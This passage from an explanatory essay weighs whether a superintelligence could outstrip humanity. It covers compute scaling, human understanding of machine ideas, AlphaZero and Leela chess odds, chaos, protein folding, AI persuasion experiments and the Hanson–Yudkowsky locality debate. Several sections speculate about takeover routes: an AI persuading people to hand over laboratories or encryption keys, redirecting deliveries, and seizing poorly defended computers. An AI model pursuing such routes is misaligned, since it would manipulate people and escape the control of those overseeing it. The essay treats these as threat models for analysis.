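All these figures count operations, and they don't show what a machine can do with them. No single number converts brain operations into machine operations, because the ratio varies from task to task. Someone might take a minute to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper. On Carlsmith's central figure, the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that minute, and a computer can get the answer with one. The brain uses its operations more efficiently on tasks that evolution has shaped it for, such as recognizing a friend in a crowd. Carlsmith describes a 2019 test in which programs that did well on standard photographs did 40–45% worse on a new set that avoided the usual backgrounds and angles.

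Evidence from AI development is more direct, since companies have trained many similar systems with different amounts of computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that each doubling of computing power lowered a language model's error in predicting text by about 3%. The improvement was regular, but a thousandfold increase cut the error by only about 30%. On Epoch AI's index, each doubling is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used.

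All of humanity has about eight billion times the computation of one brain, a difference of 33 doublings. By a crude calculation that takes the second figure literally, increasing training computing power by that factor would raise the index by about 150 points, or roughly ten years of progress at the recent rate. But nobody knows whether the relationship would hold over so large an increase, and no test is hard enough to show what a score 150 points higher would mean.

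People also draw opposite conclusions from the existing results. A sceptic can cite the steady rise of Epoch AI's index as evidence that enormous increases in computing power produce modest, regular gains. An optimist can answer that METR's time horizon has meanwhile grown about sixteenfold a year, from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take days. Both measures also reflect better algorithms and training data, so neither shows how much computing power alone contributes.

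More computing power hardly helps with some problems. One example is the kind of search Naam has in mind, which tests every possible subset of a set of components. If each test takes one operation, an H100 running for a year can handle 74 components. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which operates at the limit of physics, could handle 193 in the same time.

A better method could help far more than faster hardware. If someone found a rule that settled half of the choices in advance, the H100 could handle 148 components, most of the way to the physical limit, with the same number of operations. Such rules exist for some problems, but mathematicians suspect that others have none. Landauer's and Lloyd's limits leave room for hardware to improve on the brain, but a machine's lead over humans would depend on how many such rules remain for it to find.

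## Could a superintelligence have thoughts that humans cannot follow?

A machine that found rules for solving hard problems might be able to teach them to people. If a patient person could eventually learn everything a superintelligence knew, its lead over humanity would be one of degree. The molecule comparison implies a difference in kind, and the gap would be closer to that if people could never understand some of the superintelligence's ideas.

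### Thinking with pencil and paper

The argument that people can understand anything starts with Alan Turing's account of computation. In 1936, when a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, Turing described that person's work as a series of steps. The person looks at a symbol on the paper, follows a rule that depends on the symbol and on their state of mind, writes something down and moves to another part of the page. Turing then described machines that work in the same way and showed that one of them, now called a universal machine, can imitate any other if it is given the other machine's rules in writing.

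If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person who can follow written rules could carry out every step of its thinking, given a pencil and enough paper and time. The same is true of programs for quantum computers, because ordinary computers can simulate them, though often extremely slowly.

Damien Sullivan used this argument in the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay. He borrowed a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that shows a square containing all truths and, inside it, a branching tree of the truths that step-by-step reasoning can reach. To a newborn superintelligence, everything humanity has worked out might be as obvious as the number line is to people. It would start further along the branches and explore new ones faster, but a broad-minded person with enough time could follow it. Sullivan compared the gap to the one between a computer with 16 megabytes of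 memory and one with four kilobytes. He saw no reason to expect anything above humans that differed from them in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch. He conceded that he might be wrong and never find out, and that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory.

Hanson based his argument on language instead. He thought goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish, unlike people, cannot think abstractly at all. He added that people already know a good deal about minds in general. He accepted that one person can handle only so much complexity but denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit.

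The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can learn to understand any explanation that another mind can. He thinks this kind of universality arrives in a jump, and he uses numerals as an example. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express every whole number, and no later notation can express more. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold and that there is no higher one. If he is right, an AI could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both by using computers.

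If Deutsch is right, the only difference in kind is between minds that can explain things and everything else, and humans already have such minds. But Turing proved that his machine was universal, while nobody has a comparable proof about explanation, or even an agreed definition of it. Deutsch argues that anyone who believes in explanations beyond human reach might as well believe in the supernatural. A sceptic can reply that everything may have an explanation even if some explanations don't fit into a human mind. Humanity's record of successful explanations can't settle the matter, because it would not include an idea that nobody could grasp.

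### Carrying out a process and understanding it

Yudkowsky called Sullivan's position "flat wrong" as mathematics. His counterexample was a process that needs at least 10¹⁸ states, more than a brain can represent. The states are the machine's equivalent of the clerk's states of mind, and each has its own rules. A person carrying out the process on paper needs only the current state, the current symbol and the rule that applies to them at each step. But to understand the process, a mind has to represent all of it, notice patterns in it and work out what they mean. A human brain could do that only for small pieces of it.

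The philosopher John Searle had used a similar example in 1980. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing the language, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that the person following the rules may understand nothing, whether or not the whole system does. He wrote that he could simulate all of someone's neurons by hand and probably never glimpse their thoughts.

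This refutes the idea that being able to execute a process is the same as understanding it. But the process in the example may not contain a thought that people can't follow. Reading 10¹⁸ rules at one a second would take a person about 32 billion years, but eight billion people could share the work and finish in four years, though none of them would know all the rules. If the process were just a collection of unrelated facts, there would be no single idea to miss, and readers could understand any part they chose. The example is a problem for Sullivan only if the parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can understand them separately.

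Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would need so many states, and his second reply is about programs that are short but dense. Programmers shorten code by removing repetition, so each line does more and is usually harder to read. A sufficiently intelligent machine might write a one-page program that no human could understand because its behavior is too complicated. He suggested that a few dozen parts might be enough to make a program this hard to understand if they interacted in too many ways.

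Even without such density, people can miss simple consequences of what they already know. In the same debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of copying quantum states. In 1982, two groups proved that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied by any device. Their proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nobody had noticed the result for more than half a century, but other physicists could follow the proof once it was found, as Sullivan would expect.

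One of Yudkowsky's examples also fits Sullivan's view. He imagined an AI that has seen only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a letter, and so understands more about writing than billions of people who know a trillion words but lack that concept. The concept gives the AI an enormous advantage, but children can learn it. A new concept gives an AI a permanent advantage over people only if they cannot learn it. It is hard to give an example of such a concept, because a reader who understood the example would have learned the concept.

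Vinge, whose essay had started the debate, admitted that he had no "killer argument" for minds that people could never know. He still leaned towards that view, but he had come to take more seriously the milder possibility that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious work that the mind experienced as extraordinarily good intuition. In the exchange of posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan said he thought large companies already worked like this, since a chief executive is only human but makes decisions based on more preparation than any one person could do.

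A mind like the one Vinge describes might reach conclusions that anyone could understand for reasons that nobody, including its own conscious part, could follow. Similarly, people who recognize a friend's walk from across a street usually can't say how they recognized it.

### When speed and memory are enough

Even if Sullivan and Deutsch are right that people can in principle understand anything, the practical gap could be enormous. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 2,700 years' worth of human thinking in a day. Learning something is usually much quicker than discovering it. Students learn in a year or two what took mathematicians centuries to work out. But even if people could learn the machine's results 100 times as fast as they could have found them, one day's work would take a person about 27 years to learn, and in that time the machine would do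 about another 27 million years' worth of thinking.

Sullivan's comparison between computers has the same problem. A computer with 16 megabytes has about 4,000 times the memory of one with four kilobytes. The smaller one could in principle run the same programs if somebody kept swapping data in and out, but its owner would say that it can't run them. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times as fast as people might overwhelm them in practice, though he didn't think it likely.

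Deutsch argues that people can use computers to help them follow thoughts they couldn't follow unaided. This works when the computer does routine work, such as arithmetic, and the person still understands what the results mean. It works less well when the hard part is seeing how thousands of parts fit together, because the computer's summary may leave out details the idea depends on. If the computer does nearly all the thinking, it is doubtful that the person understands the idea.

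Universality therefore counts against the molecule comparison, because a person with enough time and paper might follow any argument, while a molecule never could. But it doesn't bring people much closer to a superintelligence, because a person would need 27 years to follow each day of the machine's work.

### Wolfram's principle

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram takes universality much further. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposes that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, which he calls the principle of computational equivalence. On this view, a turbulent stream performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's.

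Wolfram's main evidence comes from very simple programs. One of them, Rule 110, starts with a row of black and white cells and repeatedly produces a new row beneath the last. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. It is white if those three cells are all white, all black, or black only on the left, and otherwise black. Matthew Cook, who worked as Wolfram's assistant, proved that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a laptop can.

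If the principle is true, there are only two levels of computational sophistication. A single molecule drifting through empty space is on the lower level, while a turbulent gas, a human brain and a superintelligence are all on the upper one. A large enough collection of molecules is therefore already as sophisticated as humanity, and nothing can be more sophisticated than either.

This ranking leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. A gas has no goals and solves no problems for anyone. To use it to calculate a sum, someone would have to arrange its molecules precisely and know how to read the answer. Computational equality also would not protect people from a superintelligence, just as an engineer can compress a gas in a cylinder however rich its computations are.

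Wolfram's related idea of computational irreducibility is more relevant to whether people could follow a machine's thoughts. Some processes are irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them or do an equal amount of work. If a superintelligence's thinking were irreducible, people could not predict its conclusions without repeating the computation, even if they understood every rule it followed. The superintelligence would face the same limit in predicting irreducible processes in the world.

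The principle is a hypothesis. Proofs of universality cover particular systems with carefully prepared starting states, and they do not show that streams and gases compute anything comparable under ordinary conditions.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess shows that a task can be possible in principle but impossible in practice. The game has a finite number of positions, so a child with unlimited time and paper could work out perfect play. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades, and they often choose moves that experts find strange. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn the ideas behind such moves.

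To choose a move, AlphaZero looks ahead along many lines of play and picks one. The study looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that were stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. It then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, it removed the 27.1% that did not fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between humans.

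Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
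|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which justified a detour that looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, although the same sacrifice would have lost the game without the pawn's advance.

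This is good evidence that the best human players can learn at least some ideas from a superhuman system. It is weak evidence about how many, because there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The study also could not have found an unteachable concept, because it kept only concepts that another program had managed to learn. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to a single position, so the high rejection rate doesn't mean that most of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people.

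What the grandmasters learned is also uncertain. They found more of AlphaZero's moves, but nobody could state exactly what the concepts were, and according to the study, the link between two puzzles for the same concept is not immediately clear. The players may have grasped the idea, or they may have gained a feel for where such moves occur, much like Vinge's mind with its superb intuition.

The lessons did not make the players as strong as AlphaZero. The study distinguishes knowledge that machines have and people lack from computing power, and the lessons were meant to pass on only the knowledge. A player can learn to consider a queen sacrifice but not to examine thousands of lines of play before making it.

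### Proofs without understanding

In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is right without understanding why. AI systems now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, with every step spelled out. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. The program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

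Turing's clerk could do this kind of checking, since it requires seeing only one step at a time. Mathematicians who understand a proof can also say which assumption matters most, predict what would happen without it, and use the central idea on another problem. An AI-written proof that passes the check may contain an idea they can learn in an afternoon, or they may learn from it only that the theorem is true.

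A proof can be impossible for people to follow simply because it is long. Computers produced such proofs well before AI systems did. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a puzzle about colouring whole numbers red or blue. No three numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, may all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, which a person reading day and night would need about 250,000 years to finish. It is essentially a list of cases, and as far as anyone knows it contains no deep idea that a better mind would see.

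Some short theorems have no proof short enough for any physical machine to store, so neither humans nor a superintelligence could follow their proofs. This follows from a result that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936, that no method can decide for every statement whether it is provable. If a computer could always calculate, from a statement's length, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could decide this by trying every possible proof up to that limit. The shortest proofs of some theorems must therefore exceed any limit that a computer could calculate in this way.

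The proofs that could separate people from a superintelligence lie between these extremes. They would be short enough for a machine to take in as a whole, but so intricate that a person could see them only as a series of correct steps. To find out whether AI systems are producing such proofs, mathematicians can test themselves much as the grandmasters were tested, on new problems that need the same idea. If they repeatedly failed after years of study, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though a better teacher might still get the idea across. Mathematicians could rely on results that a program has checked, even without understanding them. People could not rely on a superintelligence's advice on medicine or economic policy in this way, because no program can check such advice line by line.

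## What could greater intelligence achieve in the world?

Even very clever advice on medicine or economic policy can only help as much as the problem allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can do better than a careful child. The last part of the strong claim, that a gap in ability becomes a gap in power, depends on how much of the world limits intelligence in this way. Kevin Kelly, who doubted that intelligence has a single scale, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel both think a great deal of it does. Kelly argues that discoveries have to wait for experiments, and Hoel argues that many problems have no solution much better than the ones people already use.

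### Waiting for results

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario he considers absurd. A superhuman AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, then emails orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. Kelly himself predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

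He first argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every biology paper ever published, because the papers don't contain the answer. Researchers have to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly also argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also on The Technium, that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one only if its programmers leave something out. To find out whether the omission matters, they have to compare the simulation with a real cell, at the real cell's pace. He agrees that AI will speed up science significantly, and denies only that discoveries will become instant.

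People can overlook what they could work out from existing data, as physicists did for half a century with the rule against copying quantum states, so the claim about colliders goes too far. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists other such delays. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but microscopes good enough to show cells arrived only in the seventeenth century. Some of these delays may have had practical causes instead, such as the price of cloth or the quality of glass.

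The reply also argues that a good mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognized a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven. But those few pixels were enough because the participants had all seen pictures of Napoleon before. Their reliance on a lot of earlier information fits Kelly's view better than the reply's.

Its list of four ways to speed up experiments is more useful: run each one faster, get more out of each, run many at once, and choose better ones. Suppose that one of 1,024 samples is contaminated and that a test takes a week. A laboratory that tests one sample at a time needs about ten years on average. A cleverer laboratory numbers the samples in binary, from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and makes ten mixtures. The first contains a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in the first place, the second uses the second place, and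 so on. The laboratory tests all ten mixtures at once and writes down 1 for each contaminated mixture and 0 for each clean one. In order, the ten digits are the number of the contaminated sample, so the laboratory finds it in a week.

Better experimental design has cut ten years to one week, but no design can cut it further while the test itself takes a week. A superintelligence could therefore gain an enormous amount where people now choose their experiments badly, but much less where even the shortest informative experiment takes a long time. For example, a drug meant to delay dementia by ten years is hard to test in less than ten years, unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

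### Chess with missing pieces

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, from his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says he wouldn't worry even if a machine were a hundred times smarter than people in every field. He compares the usual picture of superintelligence to the television hero Doctor Who, who can think his way out of any trap because the writers always leave him a way out. Hoel argues that real situations often have no way out. A superintelligence with only its king and pawns would lose at chess even to a weak player like himself. He guesses that great human players of the strategy game StarCraft could consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late.

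The king-and-pawns handicap is too large to need testing, but grandmasters have tested smaller ones in thousands of games against Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on the ideas behind AlphaZero. The results have surprised people who know chess far better than Hoel says he does. In the table, "blitz" means a game in which each player has only a few minutes in total.

| Leela started without | Speed of the game | Opponent | Leela's score |
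|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 60 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, former US champion | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15–3 |
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, world number two | 14–2 |
| A rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 club players and masters | 22–9 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
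| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |

Nakamura's 14–2 defeat was unusual because he had an extra knight, as The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) points out. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura was surprised to lose with an extra rook as well. Kaufman says a player who had lost a queen for a knight would normally resign. Yet Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that, of all the titled players who tried the slightly slower version of the challenge at those odds, only Xiong finished ahead.

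These results depend on training for odds games as well as raw chess strength. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, beat an ordinary version of Leela 7–3. Nine months later Awonder Liang, with almost the same rating, lost 9.5–4.5 to a version trained for such games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The same change in training led to the win over Lenderman, which Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes. The new version had learned to play from a losing position, which takes different skills from playing well from an equal one. For example, it avoids even exchanges, because trailing by nine pieces to eight is better than trailing by five to four.

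Human players do better when they have more time. Benjamin had an hour for each game, while Leela moved almost instantly, and he won the match. VnExpress, in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, explains that he won his first two games by steering into blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, an old weakness of chess programs. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, in slow games against Leela, a strong grandmaster given an extra knight would score about half the points, as would an international master, one rank lower, given an extra rook.

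At the Jerusalem event, Leela won by keeping the position complicated until its opponents made mistakes. Against perfect play it would have lost every time, as Hoel would expect. Lichess, which hosted the games, rates players' accuracy as a percentage by comparing their moves with those of another program. No player given an extra rook beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 92%.

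Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless, but the games suggest that people are poor judges of how bad a position must be before it is hopeless. The chess results apply best to conflicts between minds, in which the stronger side can recover from a disadvantage when the other makes mistakes. They apply much less to disease or particle physics, because a cell can't be tricked into dividing faster.

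### Errors that double

Hoel also asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Forecasts for next week are fairly good, but he has a real limit in mind. In a chaotic system, a small error in an observer's knowledge of the current state grows at a steady rate until the forecast is worthless, even if the observer knows the system's laws perfectly.

One simple rule that behaves this way doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops whatever stands before the decimal point. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats. Someone who measured the starting number as 0.201 would be off by only a thousandth. After four steps, they would predict 0.216, which is still close to the true value of 0.2. After eight steps, they would predict 0.456, although the true value is again 0.2. A genius would make the same error because it comes from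 the measurement, not the reasoning.

For any system whose errors double in this way, the useful length of a forecast is

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If a temperature forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 8 degrees, and errors double every two days, a forecast with a starting error of 1 degree lasts six days. Instruments a thousand times as precise allow about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 26 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days, for a total of about 46. Each improvement would require a vastly better network of instruments.

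In the real atmosphere, errors in large weather systems double every day or two, but errors in a single cloud can double in an hour or less and then spread to larger systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that this limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however precise the measurements. Better methods can still improve forecasts within that limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from past weather, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

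A planner can often do without a forecast. One reader replied to Hoel that nobody has to predict the weather if the plan works in any weather. A farmer with a greenhouse and a reservoir doesn't need to know which day it will rain. Averages are also much easier to predict than particular days, which is why people book beach holidays months ahead. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, such as setting off a political crisis next year by delaying one particular train today, but not plans that the planner can check and adjust along the way.

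### Searches that double

Naam's example of testing every combination of a set of components illustrates the second limit. A computer that tries a billion settings a second can open a lock with 40 on/off switches in 18 minutes. A computer a thousand times as fast takes about as long to open a lock with 50, so the lock's builder can cancel the whole gain by adding ten switches.

The usual answer is to settle for a good solution. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is famously hard, because the number of possible routes grows even faster than the number of switch settings. Yet without checking every route, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has found one through 1.9 million of the world's towns and villages that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest.

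This example answers the objection but also supports Hoel. People solved the problem well enough for any practical purpose even though the search is exponential. Because they did, a superintelligence could shorten the route by no more than 0.05%. Some mature engineering also has little room left for improvement. A large electric motor already turns more than 90% of its electricity into motion, so even a perfect design would save only a few per cent.

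Approximation doesn't help when a nearly right answer is worthless. A modern encryption key has at least 128 binary digits, and a guess with even one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. Unless the code has a flaw, a superintelligence would have no better chance than anyone else of guessing the key, though it might be able to persuade someone to hand it over.

### A problem that moved from the laboratory to the computer

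In Kelly's absurd scenario, an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. Protein folding is a good test of both his argument and the replies to it. A protein is a long chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists measured the first protein's shape in the late 1950s, and for decades each new one could take months or years of laboratory work.

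Searching for a protein's shape by computer looked hopeless. If each of the 100 units in a chain can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer testing a billion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal made this kind of calculation famous in 1969.

AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, avoided the search by learning from examples. It trained on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured, and it compared related proteins from different species. Two units that tend to change together as proteins evolve, for example, are probably in contact. In 2020 it entered a contest in which the organizers hold back newly measured shapes until the predictions are in. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and 90 is roughly as good as a measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions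 for more than 200 million proteins.

That result counts against the claim that thinking cannot replace experiments. Biologists can now look up in seconds many shapes that would once have taken years to measure. But AlphaFold needed earlier experiments to learn from, and the contest needed new ones to prove that the program worked. On these figures, AlphaFold made about 1,200 predictions for every measured shape, which made the data far more useful. It succeeded in a field where thousands of scientists had spent half a century depositing their results in one public archive, and few other fields have anything comparable.

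The rest of the scenario has not happened. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. Scientists now design proteins by computer, but they still make them in the laboratory to see whether they work, and many don't. Knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to predict whether a drug that sticks to it will cure or poison a patient.

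### AI against expert persuaders

A superintelligence that needed a laboratory, a factory or an encryption key might get it by persuading the people who have one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current AI systems persuade people. The experiments, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

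In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. They rated their agreement again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000 (£10 for the randomly chosen members of the public), and the debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance.

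| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters came back to study the AI that had beaten them and practise against it for eight hours. They did slightly better afterwards, though perhaps by chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

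In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by just under 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence for speed superintelligence in persuasion, but not for quality superintelligence. Nothing in the study suggests that the AI found arguments a debater could not have made with more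 time.

Most of the effect also wore off. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers detectably influenced what they gave.

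The setting favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and with paid participants. The humans could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A trusted colleague or a salesperson across a table might do better. But the AI systems were from 2025 and 2026, and none was superintelligent.

### Where a large lead is plausible

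The case for a large lead over humans is strongest in software and mathematics. Tests can check a program within minutes, and software can check a formal proof at once, so a faster or better thinker rarely has to wait for the outside world. Both fields also have much room for improvement, whereas little remains in finding the shortest route through 1.9 million towns.

In medicine, better choices would probably matter more than faster thinking. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test on people. If AI made the discovery instantly, the wait would only fall from ten years to six. But only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI picked candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Particle physics offers less scope for greater intelligence, because once theorists have learned everything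 they can from existing data, they need a new collider.

A superintelligence would have little advantage in predicting next month's weather or guessing encryption keys, because no mind can do either. It would also have little advantage in improving electric motors, because people have already made most of the improvements that physics allows.

A superintelligence could plausibly have a large advantage over people in conflicts where they have to react quickly to a complicated situation, such as defending a computer network. Judging by chess, it could win such conflicts despite a serious disadvantage in equipment, though not an unlimited one, and people would do better if they could slow the conflict down.

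The evidence suggests that AI would be moderately more persuasive than a person in each conversation and could hold vastly more conversations. A 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people would take about 1,300 canvassers working full-time for a year. Copies of an AI could do it in an afternoon, if that many people agreed to talk to them. A lasting shift of one or two points could decide a close election, but it falls far short of controlling what people think.

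*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly and an earlier piece by Hoel, argues that a dangerous AI would need a lead only in the few skills that matter for getting its way. Human defences might fail against one of those skills while holding against all the others. The essay concedes that raw materials could still be the main obstacle, because mining, refining and building are slow. Even an AI that could break into any computer network would need trucks to deliver its steel, though it might be able to redirect other people's deliveries.

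## Would one system outrun the world, or would the world advance with it?

The strong claim compares a superintelligence with civilization, and civilization will be using AI too. An AI that tried to redirect other people's steel, for example, would probably have to get past AI systems guarding the deliveries. If one project pulls far ahead of the rest, its system will face a world with much weaker tools. But if improvements spread quickly, the best system may be only slightly better than thousands of others, and its lead over civilization would be small even if its lead over any unaided person were enormous.

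Locality is the degree to which rapid improvement stays within one project instead of spreading through the world economy. Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of their 2008 debate on it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and "foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson also expected rapid change, since his growth modes point to an economy that doubles within weeks. But he expected the whole world to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected the rapid improvement to happen in a single AI.

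### The inventor of the mouse

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Many tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop that eventually leads to better versions of the first tool. UberTool has found a loop that works unusually well. It keeps its main improvements to itself and continues improving its tools until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that such loops usually run out of improvements quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

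The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed about a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen much of modern computing, yet his tools did not make his own team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argues that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

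Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference was how quickly a competitor could incorporate its output into itself. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains unchanged. Intel's loop has the same weakness. On this view, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about an AI that can rewrite itself.

Hanson also compared forecasts of a takeoff to business plans in which sales start slowly and then shoot upwards, though very few million-dollar investments earn billions. Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would never take off, but pointed out that companies like Microsoft and Google exist. If thousands of projects try, at least one could succeed even if the success rate is low.

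Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide whether one system outran the world, but disagreed about which conditions would hold. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if winning once makes it easier to win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to seize a resource can easily defend it. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, if rivals share standards, or if they buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted these and added that an AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

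### Can AI systems trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky's main argument for locality is that AI systems would find it hard to share improvements. It has four steps:

1. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own internal concept of it. Even if they run the same code, one cannot simply insert its new thoughts into the other.
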